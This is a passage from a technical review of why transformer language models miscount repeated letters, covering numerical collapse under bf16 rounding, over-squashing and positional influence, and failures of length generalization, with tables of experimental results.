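For $n/(n+1)$, the step from one count to the next becomes smaller than the bf16 spacing of 1/256 at $n = 15$. The first two counts to round to the same value are 18 and 19 r's, whose values of 242.53/256 and 243.20/256 both become 243/256. The groups of merged counts then grow quickly. All counts from 73 to 101 share one value, and all counts from 511 upward round to exactly 1.

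For $1/(n+1)$, the step is just as small, but the numbers are close to zero, where the spacing is much finer. The step falls below the spacing only at $n = 180$, and the first collision comes at 189 and 190. The table gives the first collision for these and three other ways to encode a count, assuming that the computer rounds to the nearest bf16 number:

| Value in the coordinate | First two counts with the same bf16 value |
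|---|---|
| $1 + 1/(n+1)$ | 13 and 14 |
| $n/(n+1)$ | 18 and 19 |
| $n/(n+20{,}000)$ | 162 and 163 |
| $1/(n+1)$ | 189 and 190 |
| $n$ | 256 and 257 |

The first row applies if the residual stream already holds a 1 in the coordinate to which attention adds $1/(n+1)$. The sum is then close to 1, where representable numbers are spaced more coarsely, so much of the precision of a small number is lost. The third row is the construction of Shaffy and colleagues with $\gamma = 20{,}000$. This large $\gamma$ keeps the stored values small and finely spaced.

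How much a model loses to rounding depends on both the number format and how the model encodes the count. A vector has hundreds of coordinates, and two counts become indistinguishable only if they round to the same value in every one. A single bf16 coordinate can take more than 60,000 values, but collapse still occurs because averaging squeezes many counts into a small part of that range.

In a finer format, collapse starts at longer runs. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, $n/(n+1)$ first rounds to the same value for two consecutive lengths at $n = 4{,}140$ and $n = 4{,}141$. Many chips also use this format for the sums inside an operation and round only the result to bf16. Operators who want faster answers convert models to coarser formats, which is called quantization. With four significant binary digits, as in some 8-bit formats, $n/(n+1)$ already rounds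 to the same value for $n = 4$ and $n = 5$. Barbero and colleagues warn that quantization will cause collapse on shorter strings.

### Measurements from 2024

Barbero and colleagues looked for collapse in Gemma 7B, a subword model from Google. Their prompt asked how many ones a sequence contained, then gave a run of ones. They compared the model's last-layer vector for this prompt with the one for the same prompt plus one more 1. At about 50 digits, the largest difference between the two vectors in any coordinate was close to the precision of the number format. With random digits ending in either one 1 or two, the difference also shrank with length, but much more slowly.

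Simple averaging suggests why varied digits help. In a run of 1s, the average consists almost entirely of 1s, so another 1 moves it by only about $1/n^2$. With random digits, the average is far from a pure 1, and another 1 moves it by about $1/n$. At 50 digits, these shifts are roughly 0.0004 and 0.02. Gemma's many layers could change these numbers considerably, but the measurements rank the two cases in the same order.

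The comparison with machine precision is only a rough guide. Two vectors can be very close and still differ in bf16 if the coordinates that distinguish them are near zero. A difference near the rounding limit also doesn't prove that a model will answer wrongly, and the model may have lost the count for other reasons long before the difference gets that small.

The study measured counting errors mainly in Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model from the same year. The four tasks were adding up 1 + 1 + … + 1, counting the ones in a run of ones, counting the ones in a random string that was 70 percent ones, and counting how often a word occurred in a sentence. The researchers asked for the answer alone, written steps, or written steps after a few worked examples. Errors grew quickly with length on all four tasks. Gemma 7B, tested only on the first three tasks, was even less accurate.

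Gemini's most common answer was 100. On the first two tasks, its errors were relatively small when the true answer was near 100, as expected from a model that often guesses that number. Random strings of length 100 have a true count of about 70, and the error was not smaller at that length. Barbero and colleagues conclude that Gemini was probably making a rough estimate instead of counting.

Such guessing is consistent with collapse, because a model that can't distinguish 90 from 110 may well output a round number common in its training text. But a model that never learned to count exactly would behave the same way. The researchers could not examine Gemini's internal vectors, and the random strings and ordinary sentences were not runs of one symbol. The theorem most directly explains why neighboring counts in a run become hard to separate, which would produce small errors but doesn't account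 for an error of 30.

Tokenization complicates both sets of measurements. A subword tokenizer may group several digits of "11111" into one token, so runs of different lengths can contain different tokens, not just different numbers of the same token, and this can keep their vectors apart. Barbero and colleagues tried to limit this effect, but they acknowledge that tokenization makes collapse harder to study.

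A character-level model has no such accidental help, because its inputs for 80 and 81 r's are exactly the pair of sequences the theorem describes. It also reaches the critical length sooner. If a tokenizer packed four r's into each token, a subword model would need a run of 200 r's to get 50 identical tokens, while a character-level model would need only 50. The theorem therefore applies more directly to character-level models than to the models in which Barbero and colleagues measured collapse. The length at which it matters in a character-level model is still unknown.

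### Ways to keep the vectors apart

One remedy is to break up the run. When Gemma had to copy a long string of ones, the vectors for neighboring lengths converged, but adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. This test measured the distance between vectors on a copying task and did not measure counting accuracy.

The distance may also come from the length of the last group rather than the total count. Adding a 1 to "111,111,1" gives "111,111,11", in which the last group has two digits instead of one. A model could use that difference to separate the strings without encoding how many groups there are. Commas thus remove one obstacle to counting, but the network still has to add up the groups.

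Barbero and colleagues recommend another remedy, sliding-window attention, which limits each position to a fixed number of recent tokens, as some layers of Gemma 2 do. The attention weights stop shrinking once the window is full. But a head that covers only the last 100 characters can't distinguish a run of 150 from a run of 151 by its own average, so other heads or later layers would have to combine the windows.

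Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with α-entmax, which subtracts a threshold from the scores and gives every token below it a weight of exactly zero. Adding irrelevant tokens therefore need not reduce the weight on relevant ones. They prove that, for some families of inputs, α-entmax keeps the vectors before and after adding a token a fixed distance apart at any length. In an experiment on such a case, the distance fell rapidly toward zero with softmax, but α-entmax preserved it up to 128,000 tokens.

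This result does not solve the problem for a run of r's. The proof assumes that attention selects a few tokens from a long input, but a count needs every match. Without position information, all r's have the same score, so α-entmax gives them equal weights, just as softmax does. If position lowers the scores of distant r's below the threshold, the head can't count them. Sparse attention should help more in a mixed string, where it can give all other letters a weight of exactly zero so that they don't inflate the count. Vasylenko and colleagues note that a fixed degree of sparsity may exclude too much when many tokens matter, and they add a learned adjustment that depends on length.

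### Repetition and length in speech models

A longer run adds both repetition and input length, so either could cause errors. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, separated the two in text-to-speech models. These models have to speak a word the right number of times but never state a count, so the results are only indirect evidence about letter counting.

The researchers wrote sentences such as "The dog was very … very big", with 1 to 32 copies of one word. For each sentence with at least two copies, they made a control of the same length by replacing the copies with different words, such as "quite", "really" and "truly". At six or more copies, six models from three families spoke the right number of words in 94.3 percent of the controls but only 18.2 percent of the repetitive sentences. Accuracy on the repetitive sentences fell from 40.5 percent at six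 copies to 6.8 percent at 32. With fewer than six copies, results were similar for both kinds of sentence.

To count the spoken words, the researchers used a speech recognizer that transcribes each short stretch of sound independently. They rejected Whisper, a better-known recognizer, because it miscounted repeated words itself. On recordings with a known number of copies, its transcripts contained a median of a quarter of the copies and were often empty.

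Errors also occurred when neighboring words differed. A further test with four models varied how many different words a sentence cycled through. Accuracy was 10.4 percent with one repeated word, 47.9 percent with two alternating words, 73.6 percent with four and 93.1 percent with eight. This improvement resembles the difference between repeated and varied digits in Gemma. But putting a comma, a full stop or "and" between the copies hardly improved accuracy, which is another reason not to treat separators as a general fix for miscounting.

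Borodin and colleagues also tested whether diluted attention predicts which outputs fail, since a model that spreads its attention evenly over many similar copies should have more trouble keeping track of them. Among outputs from the same model with the same number of copies, flatter attention instead tended to go with more accurate counts, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.59 on three measures of flatness. The researchers caution that concentrated attention could be a result of failure rather than its cause, because a model that gets stuck on one word may then concentrate its attention there.

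In the five models measured, small differences in internal state could grow by a factor of 21 to 348 from one repetition to the next. This contradicted the original expectation that each repetition would pull the state closer to a fixed point, until different counts became inseparable. The number of distinguishable states rose more slowly in repetitive text, at 0.46 times the rate in the controls, but it kept rising in nearly all the models.

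These findings are evidence against the idea that every repetition error comes from states becoming nearly identical. They are consistent with the theorems, which concern how much one more copy changes the final vector of a very long input. The growth factors describe the direction in which differences grow most, but the difference that encodes the count may lie in another direction. The speech models also have to track their progress while producing the copies, whereas a model answering a counting question receives the complete run first.

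The older speech system VITS did not have this problem. It predicts a duration for each input token, so every written copy produces its own stretch of audio and the system never needs a total. F5-TTS, which estimates one duration for the whole recording, did much worse on repetitive sentences than on controls. Supplying the correct duration helped F5-TTS on sentences with fewer than 12 copies but not on those with more.

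### Errors that come too early for collapse

Collapse can't account for most of the counting errors in short strings. In the bf16 example, $n/(n+1)$ has a different value for every count up to 18, and Gemma's vectors came close to the rounding limit only at about 50 repeated digits. A model that miscounts the two r's in "berry" must be failing for another reason. Venkatesh found in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) that a model can miscount even a list of ten identical words while still representing the correct count internally.

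Mixed strings also reach the limit at greater lengths than runs do, yet GPT-4o mini's direct answers were already nearly always wrong on Zhang and colleagues' strings of 30 to 40 letters. Gemma's vectors stayed distinct on longer strings of varied digits, but GPT-4o mini is a different model and its vectors are not public.

Collapse is a more plausible cause when the input is a run of dozens or hundreds of identical characters and the model confuses neighboring counts. Researchers could test this directly by training a character-level model on such runs, then running it in both bf16 and 32-bit arithmetic. If rounding causes the errors, many of them should disappear in 32-bit. If the errors remain, the network is failing to use differences that are still present in its internal values.

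## Over-squashing: unequal influence of early and late characters

In representational collapse, the final vectors of two strings become too similar. A related problem, called over-squashing, can arise within a single string when some characters influence the final vector much less than others. The term comes from work on graph neural networks.

### From graphs to the causal mask

A graph neural network processes nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node updates its vector with messages from its neighbors. After two layers, it also has information from its neighbors' neighbors, and the number of nodes it draws on can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) argues that the network must squeeze all this information into vectors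 of fixed size, and therefore fails to pass on signals from distant nodes. *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2021) describes this over-squashing more precisely and traces it to bottlenecks in the graph.

A transformer is a graph network if we treat each character as a node and each attention weight as a link. The causal mask makes the links run one way, from earlier characters to later ones. The last position receives information from the whole string, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that this position has the most over-squashing and is the only one the model uses to predict the next token.

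### Paths through the layers

Barbero and colleagues measure the influence of the character at position $i$ by a derivative. It shows how strongly a small change in the starting vector $x_i$ changes the final vector $y_n$ at the last position. They prove an upper bound on this derivative, which for three layers is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le k_2 \le n} \bar\alpha^{(3)}_{n,k_2}\,\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar\alpha_{j,k} = \frac{\alpha_{j,k}}{\beta} + \delta_{j,k}.$$

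Each term in the sum corresponds to a path from character $i$ to the last position, with one step per layer. Each step either stays in place or moves to the right. Its weight is $\alpha_{j,k}/\beta$, where $\alpha_{j,k}$ is the attention weight and the constant $\beta$ represents normalization. If the step stays in place, its weight increases by 1 to account for the residual stream. The constant $C$ accounts for the MLPs and the final normalization.

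In a string of five characters, the first character has 15 paths to the final position through three layers, one for each choice of $k_1$ and $k_2$ from 1 to 5 with $k_1 \le k_2$. The fifth character has only one path, which stays at the fifth position in every layer. The gap widens quickly with depth and length. The s in "strawberry" has about 28 million paths to the final position through 24 layers, while the y has one.

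The number of paths doesn't determine the influence, because paths have different weights. Suppose attention is uniform, so that position $k$ averages the first $k$ characters with a weight of $1/k$ each, and there is no residual stream. After two such layers, the share of character $i$ in the last of five vectors is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=i}^{5}\frac{1}{k}.$$

The first character is part of all five averages from the first layer, and the fifth is part of only one. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, gives an exact formula for any number of layers, with and without a residual stream. It yields these shares:

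| Position | Paths, three layers | Share, one layer | Share, two layers | Share, three layers | Share, two layers, half residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

In the last column, each layer mixes the attention average and the position's previous vector in equal parts. The fifth character now has the largest share, even though it has only one path, because the residual stream carries it to the end without diluting it.

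Averaging the final vectors of all positions, instead of using only the last one, favors early characters even more when attention is uniform, because the average then has exactly the same effect as one more attention layer. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives a bound for this kind of read-out too.

### Identical letters with unequal weight

Changing an a to an r raises the number of r's by one at any position, so a network that adds up the contributions of the r's must give every position the same influence. In the two-layer example without a residual stream, the r in "raaaa" has a share of 0.46, but the three r's in "aarrr" have a combined share of only 0.29. The final vector therefore contains more of the letter r for "raaaa" than for "aarrr". In "strawberry", the shares of the three r's would be 0.143, 0.034 and 0.021, so the first would count for more than twice as much as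 the other two together.

A transformer can avoid this with one layer of uniform attention, which weighs all characters equally. The histogram construction of Yehudai and colleagues needs only one layer. A head in a later layer can also weigh letters equally if earlier layers have left the letters' vectors largely unchanged. The risk is greatest when a network mixes letters with their neighbors before counting them, which is plausible in a language model because it has to recognize words.

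Text after the word also reduces the imbalance. Suppose the letters of "strawberry" occupy positions 31 to 40 of a 60-character prompt. In the same two-layer example, the first r has 1.4 times the influence of the third, compared with 6.8 times when the word appears alone. Unequal influence should therefore matter more in long strings than in single words.

### Gemini 1.5 and the last digit

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues used a copying task to test the effect of position. They asked Gemini 1.5 for the first digit of a 0 followed by a run of 1s, and for the last digit of a run of 1s followed by a 0. The right answer was 0 in both cases. Gemini named the first digit much more reliably than the last. When asked for the last digit, it began to answer 1 at a sequence length of only about 300.

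The model did better with a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 and that it should check carefully. It also did better when alternating 1s and 0s replaced the run of 1s. Barbero and colleagues explain all three results with their bound. The first digit has more paths, the hint changes the attention weights, and in an alternating string the final digit also occurs at earlier positions, which have more paths.

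Both improvements have simpler explanations, so neither shows that more information about the last digit reached the final vector. The string contains only 0s and 1s, so a hint that the answer may not be 1 nearly reveals that it is 0. In an alternating string, half the digits are 0, so a model that has lost information about the last digit is less likely to favor 1.

The comparison is also less direct because the question came after the digits, so the 0 at the end of the run was not the last token and had many paths to the final position. In another test, the digits came last and only the order of the instructions before them varied. The order affected accuracy, but Gemini eventually failed with both versions. The difference between first and last digits is therefore good evidence that position matters, but it doesn't show that the number of paths is the reason.

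### What the bound leaves out

An upper bound can prove that a character has little influence only if the bound is small. The constant $C$ grows with every layer. If an MLP can pass on a change at full size and normalization leaves it unchanged, $C$ doubles with each layer and reaches about 17 million after 24 layers. For a character at the last position, the sum is never below 1, because the residual stream contributes at least 1 at every step. Barbero and colleagues write that the last token's information survives only if the last position attends strongly to itself in every layer. This conflicts with their own formula, in which the residual stream preserves that information without any attention.

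They also treat the attention weights as independent of the input. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) criticizes this because it leaves out the effect of queries and keys. The omission matters especially for counting. In CountAttend, the other construction of Yehudai and colleagues, the earlier r's affect the result only by reducing the attention weight on the last token. If the weights were fixed, these r's would have no influence, although they all have equal influence in the real computation.

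Treating normalization as a constant is a further simplification, because its actual effect depends on the size of the vector. Barbero and colleagues say the derivation would also work without these assumptions but would give a far more complicated bound.

Even an accurate derivative might not predict errors. *gLSTM* (2025) reports that the size of the derivative did not correlate with graph networks' performance on a recall task. The networks ran out of room to store information even when their outputs remained sensitive to it. *Position* (2026) found that reducing over-squashing did not consistently make graph networks more accurate, and questions whether over-squashing matters in practice. Neither result is about transformers that count, but both are reasons not to infer miscounting from a small derivative alone.

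### Influence in trained models

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how a token's influence varies with its position in ten subword language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For 1,000 texts of 256 tokens each, they calculated how much a small change in each token's embedding would change the probability of the predicted next token. Influence was often high at the beginning and end of the text and low in the middle.

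They then tried to predict these profiles from the paths. They scored each prediction by the average distance its influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. With attention alone, the predicted influence collapsed onto the first token, and the distance was 0.62. Weighting attention and the residual stream equally in every layer only lowered it to 0.60. When they instead weighted the two by their relative strength measured in each layer, the distance fell to 0.09.

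Barbero and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the final vector depends only on the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity. Their proof uses the same equal mix of attention and residual stream, which would give the first character 99.6 percent of the influence after 24 layers in the five-character example. They expected other mechanisms to prevent this in practice, and the measurements confirm that it doesn't happen in the trained models.

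Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute the profiles to the causal mask, which favors early tokens, and to the residual stream and many position encodings, which favor recent ones. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) likewise finds that relative position encodings partly offset the mask's effect.

Barbero and colleagues had attributed the influence of recent tokens to training, but Chowdhury found the U shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference. Training increased the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000 and added sharp peaks where one document ended and another began. Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't remove the imbalance, but cautions that the derivative doesn't directly measure how well a model retrieves information.

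The advantage of early tokens is less certain. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured influence layer by layer in short texts. The preference for recent tokens grew steadily with depth, while the slight preference for early ones shrank. The pattern remained stable when they scrambled the words.

All three studies of trained models used ordinary text, in which the last few words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. A model that has to count may distribute its attention differently. If the U shape persists, letters in the middle of a long string are most at risk, whereas path counting alone would suggest that letters at the end are.

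### Attention on the first token

Trained models often put much of their attention on the first token, which is usually a boundary token with no content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this protects the other tokens from excessive mixing. In a head they examined in Gemma 7B, the boundary token had a very small value vector, so when the head puts nearly all its attention there, it adds almost nothing to the other tokens' residual streams.

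To test this, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma's vectors. The change spread much further when they removed the boundary token. They suggest this test as a practical way to measure over-squashing, a problem the 2024 paper had left open. However, removing the token may also damage the model in other ways. When they trained small models with a boundary token always in the first position and then removed it, the prediction loss jumped from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its boundary token as much, the test partly compares a working model with a broken one.

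Two other findings fit this explanation. Strong attention to the first token was almost absent in small models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts. It also increased with model size. In Llama 3.1, 46 percent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token at least 80 percent of their attention on average, compared with 78 percent of heads in the 405-billion-parameter model.

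The 2024 paper treats a small derivative as a sign of lost information, whereas the 2025 paper treats a large one as a sign of too much mixing. To count accurately, a model should keep each letter's vector separate from the others until a head counts the matches, and that head should then respond equally to every match. Attention on the first token could help keep the vectors separate, but Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues did not test counting.

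Strong attention to a boundary token doesn't prove that a head is inactive, either. In Shaffy and colleagues' space-counting construction with $\gamma = 20{,}000$, 100 spaces take half a percent of the attention from the boundary token, and the size of that share encodes the count. A head that works this way would look almost the same as an inactive one unless researchers checked whether that small share changes with the number of matches.

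## Why counting breaks beyond the lengths seen in training

A transformer may miscount strings of 100 characters if its training strings ended at 50, even when rounding, small weights and uneven influence don't prevent it from counting them correctly. Training rewards correct answers only on the training strings, and many different rules give correct answers up to length 50 but differ on longer strings. Answering correctly on those longer strings is called length generalization.

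Two simple rules would score 100 percent in training but fail on longer strings. A model trained only on strings of 50 characters can count a letter by multiplying its share of attention by 50. On a string of 100 characters with ten r's, that share is 0.1, so the model answers 5. A model trained on runs of one symbol, up to 50 long, can learn a table that pairs each position with a count, but the table has no entry for position 51.

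### From 50 to 100

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested whether models that have learned to count to 50 can continue to 100. They trained small transformers with one, two or four layers on strings in which every symbol is one token. The models output a running count at each position, so the correct labels for "aaaa" are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each number is also a single token, whereas a character-level language model would write 51 as two digits. Both digits would be familiar from smaller numbers, but the model would still have to produce them for a count that never appeared in its training.

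Strings longer than those in training normally use position vectors that were never trained. To avoid this, Chang and Bisk numbered the positions of each training string from a random starting point. They also added the list from 1 to 100 to the training data so that the models would know the number tokens above 50. The transformers learned to recite the list perfectly, but their accuracy on counts above 50 was 0 percent.

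Transformers without position information, or with rotary position embedding, could not learn to count at the training lengths. They scored 2 percent, as expected from a model that gives the same answer at all 50 positions of a run. Adding a boundary token raised accuracy at those lengths to 100 percent, consistent with the theory of softmax attention, but accuracy at lengths above 50 stayed at 0 percent.

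In another version, strings of b's went up to 100 while strings of a's stopped at 50. Most models could then count a's beyond 50 at least fairly well, but they had already learned those counts from the b's. A stricter version, called shifted start, opens each string with a number from which the count continues. For example, a string that opens with 30 and has 50 a's ends at 80. The model learns to output every number up to 100 without processing more than 50 a's.

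Two further tasks never require the model to output a number it didn't see in training. In modular counting, the model reports the remainder when the count is divided by 10, so the answer for 57 a's is 7. In selective counting, the string mixes ten symbols, and at each position the model reports how many times that position's symbol has occurred so far. No symbol occurs more than ten times, even in test strings longer than those used in training. This task is the closest to counting letters in text.

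The table shows the percent accuracy of four-layer models on inputs longer than those seen in training. Each entry gives the best of five training runs, followed by the median in parentheses. The last task combines selective and modular counting, using remainders after division by 4.

| Model | Shifted start | Modular | Selective | Selective and modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position information | 46 (39) | 12 (12) | 100 (100) | 92 (91) |
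| Transformer, sine-wave vectors | 49 (37) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 98 (70) |
| Transformer, learned vectors | 52 (27) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 97 (95) |
| Transformer, rotary | 99 (97) | 12 (12) | 53 (48) | 40 (39) |
| Transformer, position in one coordinate | 84 (31) | 12 (10) | 98 (95) | 55 (50) |
| Simple recurrent network | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 85 (82) | 100 (100) |
| LSTM | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
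| S4 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 73 (67) | 38 (36) |
| Mamba | 98 (52) | 17 (11) | 97 (97) | 60 (58) |
| RWKV-v6 | 94 (84) | 13 (9) | 100 (98) | 57 (55) |

These scores overstate the models' performance, because Chang and Bisk report the best result from any point in each training run. The gaps between the best and median scores also show that some models found a general rule only by luck.

The rotary model scored 99 percent on shifted start, but when Chang and Bisk extended the test to 200 a's and widened the range of position numbers in training to match, accuracy on counts above 50 fell to 22 percent. That is about 33 correct answers out of 150, so the retrained model must have missed many counts between 51 and 100 that the first model got right. Chang and Bisk know of no general rule by which a transformer could solve this task, and they regard counts larger than any in training as the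 main unsolved obstacle.

### Why the best position encoding depends on the task

None of the position encodings did well on every task. In modular counting, the string is a run of a's, so attention returns the same average whatever its weights. Rotary embedding changes only the weights, so it cannot change that average. Sine-wave and learned vectors are added to each symbol's vector, which makes the a's distinguishable. The network can then find the first position and work out the remainder from its distance to the current one. Chang and Bisk found that these networks grouped positions by their last digit, as this method requires.

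The method counts positions, so it works only when every symbol is an a. Selective counting must count every r equally, wherever it appears. Chang and Bisk suggest that the network identifies the first token and then uses it as a reference, like a boundary token. With $n$ tokens so far and $k$ matches, later layers can compute $1/n$ and $k/n$, and from these the count $k$. The causal mask is enough to find the first token in a mixed string, since that token attends only to itself.

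Position information can interfere with this method. With two layers, the transformer without position information scored 94 percent on selective counting beyond the training length, while the one with learned position vectors scored 14 percent. With four layers, both reached 100 percent, so the deeper network could learn to ignore position. Adding a boundary token raised the one-layer transformer with learned position vectors from 11 to 99 percent and the one without position information from 9 to 99.5 percent.

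Rotary embedding benefited less from the boundary token, rising from 30 to 68 percent with one layer but falling from 49 to 41 percent with two. This encoding makes the attention score between two symbols depend on their distance. Chang and Bisk found that these attention scores varied more with position than those of any other encoding they compared, and they suspect that the network cannot easily undo this effect. Many language models use rotary embedding but have far more layers than these networks, so the results don't apply to them directly.

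### Recurrent networks

A simple recurrent network computes its state $h_t$ as

$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the new symbol, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The weights are the same at every step, so the network can go from 50 to 51 by the operation that took it from 49 to 50. The LSTM, a design from 1997, adds gates that control what the state keeps. It scored 100 percent on every task in the table, even with a single layer. The simple network fell short only on selective counting.

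S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent designs that compete with transformers as language models. They leave out the nonlinear function when they carry the state forward, so that training can process all positions in parallel. Chang and Bisk suspect that this makes the state less flexible and causes the poorer results, but they did not test this by putting the function back. S4 solved modular counting but did badly on selective counting, while Mamba and RWKV did the reverse.

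The comparison supports the view that updating a state step by step makes it easier to extend a count. It does not show that the LSTM can count without limit, because the tests stopped at counts of 100 and the LSTM's state also has finite precision.

### Trained at 50, tested at 400

Yehudai and colleagues tested query count more directly. They trained transformers on strings of 50 tokens from an alphabet of 32 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 400 tokens. The error rose sharply as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens.

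They attribute this failure to the architecture, but their setup allows at least two simpler causes. Their models learned a separate vector for each position, and training on 50-token sequences leaves the vectors for later positions untrained. The fixed length also lets a model learn to multiply each symbol's share of the sequence by 50 instead of learning a general rule. At length 400, each symbol occurs about 12.5 times on average, but such a model would answer about 1.6.

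Chang and Bisk's selective counting task shows that transformers can avoid this failure under some conditions. Their four-layer models also used learned position vectors, but the position numbers were shifted randomly during training, so every vector was trained. The models counted with 100 percent accuracy on strings up to twice the training length. However, the counts never exceeded ten, whereas the counts in Yehudai and colleagues' work grew with the length of the string.

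### Which counts should carry over

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed the formal framework behind most current theory. It builds on C-RASP, a small programming language whose basic operation counts the positions so far that meet a condition. A program can compare these counts with each other or with constants. For example, $\#a - \#b > 0$ tests whether a's outnumber b's, and $\#r = 3$ tests for exactly three r's. A program can also count the positions where an earlier test succeeded, which adds a layer.

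Huang and colleagues proved that transformers generalize to longer strings on tasks that C-RASP can express, if training follows an idealized procedure. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that in this procedure, a series of transformers trained on longer and longer strings converge on the same algorithm. The guarantee applies to transformers without position information and to those with absolute position vectors, so it doesn't cover rotary embedding.

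A program that reports counts from one to ten needs only the tests $\#r = 1$ to $\#r = 10$, however long the string is. The theory therefore predicts that selective counting can generalize, and in Chang and Bisk's experiment it did for the kinds of transformer that the guarantee covers. The same reasoning does not apply to larger counts. A program with tests up to $\#r = 50$ and one with tests up to $\#r = 100$ give the same answers on every string with at most 50 r's, so training on such strings gives no reason to prefer the longer program.

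The framework also allows position vectors that repeat after a fixed number of places. This is consistent with transformers succeeding at modular counting on runs of a's, where the last digit of the position gives the answer. When the a's are scattered among other letters, position no longer gives the remainder, and C-RASP has no operation for remainders.

### How long the training strings must be

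Huang and colleagues guarantee that some training length is enough, but they don't specify which one. That length matters in practice because a larger model may not make up for short training strings. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on addition with models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters. After training on 15-digit numbers, the models could not add 20-digit numbers, but training on 30-digit numbers did generalize to 60 digits.

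For one-layer C-RASP programs, Chen and colleagues had found a limit that grows polynomially with the program's largest constant. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate such a limit for every program with two or more layers. Their proof writes equations as C-RASP programs, using the number of copies of each symbol as the value of a variable. A program accepts some string only if its equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Two programs can therefore agree up to an enormous length and then differ, and no general method can predict where.

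This worst-case result doesn't mean that a simple letter count needs enormous training strings. If the transformer also has fixed precision throughout, there is a limit to the training length needed, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the program. For example, the test "at least 1,000 r's" takes only a few digits to write, but no string with fewer than 1,000 r's can distinguish it from "at least 1,001 r's".

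Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate a sufficient training length for an idealized one-layer transformer. Apart from a constant factor, it is the larger of

$$2^{p/g} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{W^2\,\Delta^7\,m^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $g$ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, and $W$ measures the size of the weights. The position vectors repeat every $\Delta$ positions, the alphabet has $m$ symbols, attention can treat positions up to $\tau$ apart specially, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. With an alphabet of 256 byte values, $m^6$ alone is about 280 trillion. The formula can show what makes a task harder, but it isn't useful for choosing a training length.

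The proof replaces each long string with a short one in which the symbols that receive attention have nearly the same proportions. If the trained model is right on the short string, it must be nearly right on the long one. This shortening preserves proportions but not counts, so the bound is of little use for totals that grow with the string. Izzo and colleagues also used proportions and averages in their experiments. The error leveled off on long strings, at a lower level when the training strings were longer.

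*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) extends the theory to more layers and includes the number of training strings. It studies fixed-precision transformers without position information. Such a network behaves like a machine that can move forward through a finite set of states but never back. On a run of r's, it must eventually stay in one state and give the same answer for every longer run, as in representational collapse. If two such networks give the same answers on all strings up to a certain length, they do so on all strings, but each has a highest count it can distinguish.

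This picture also explains why a few long strings can teach more than many short ones. Suppose a random string over an alphabet of $s$ symbols must produce $C$ particular symbols to reach the last state. A string of length $C$ does this with probability only $s^{-C}$, whereas a string of length $sC$ does it about half the time. Henry and colleagues confirmed the general pattern on tasks such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet had occurred, with test strings five times as long as the training strings. None of their tasks required a total, but the same problem affects letter counting. If all 26 letters are equally common, a random string needs 312 characters to contain twelve r's on average.

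*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) addresses the gap between these pessimistic bounds and the fairly quick generalization seen in some experiments. It measures a string's length after compressing repeated parts, and by that measure the required training length grows only polynomially. Short training strings may still not be enough, because a short compressed string can stand for a very long one, as "80 r's" stands for 80 characters.

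### A wrong rule or weights that are too small

A model can fail on longer strings because it learned a shortcut, such as the table of positions or the constant factor. It can also fail because it learned the right method with weights large enough only for the training lengths. Shaffy and colleagues proved that the weights a simple counting layer needs grow with the maximum length. Training on short strings doesn't push the weights beyond the size those strings need.

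The two explanations predict different errors. In the simplest space-counting layer of Shaffy and colleagues, a $\gamma$ of 5,000 is enough for strings of up to 50 characters. For a run of 400 spaces, that layer would predict about 370, while a shortcut that multiplies the share of spaces by 50 would predict 50. Attention that leaks to other characters also produces gradual errors. If the score gap is just large enough to keep the leakage below half a count at length 50, the leakage at length 400 is at most about four counts.

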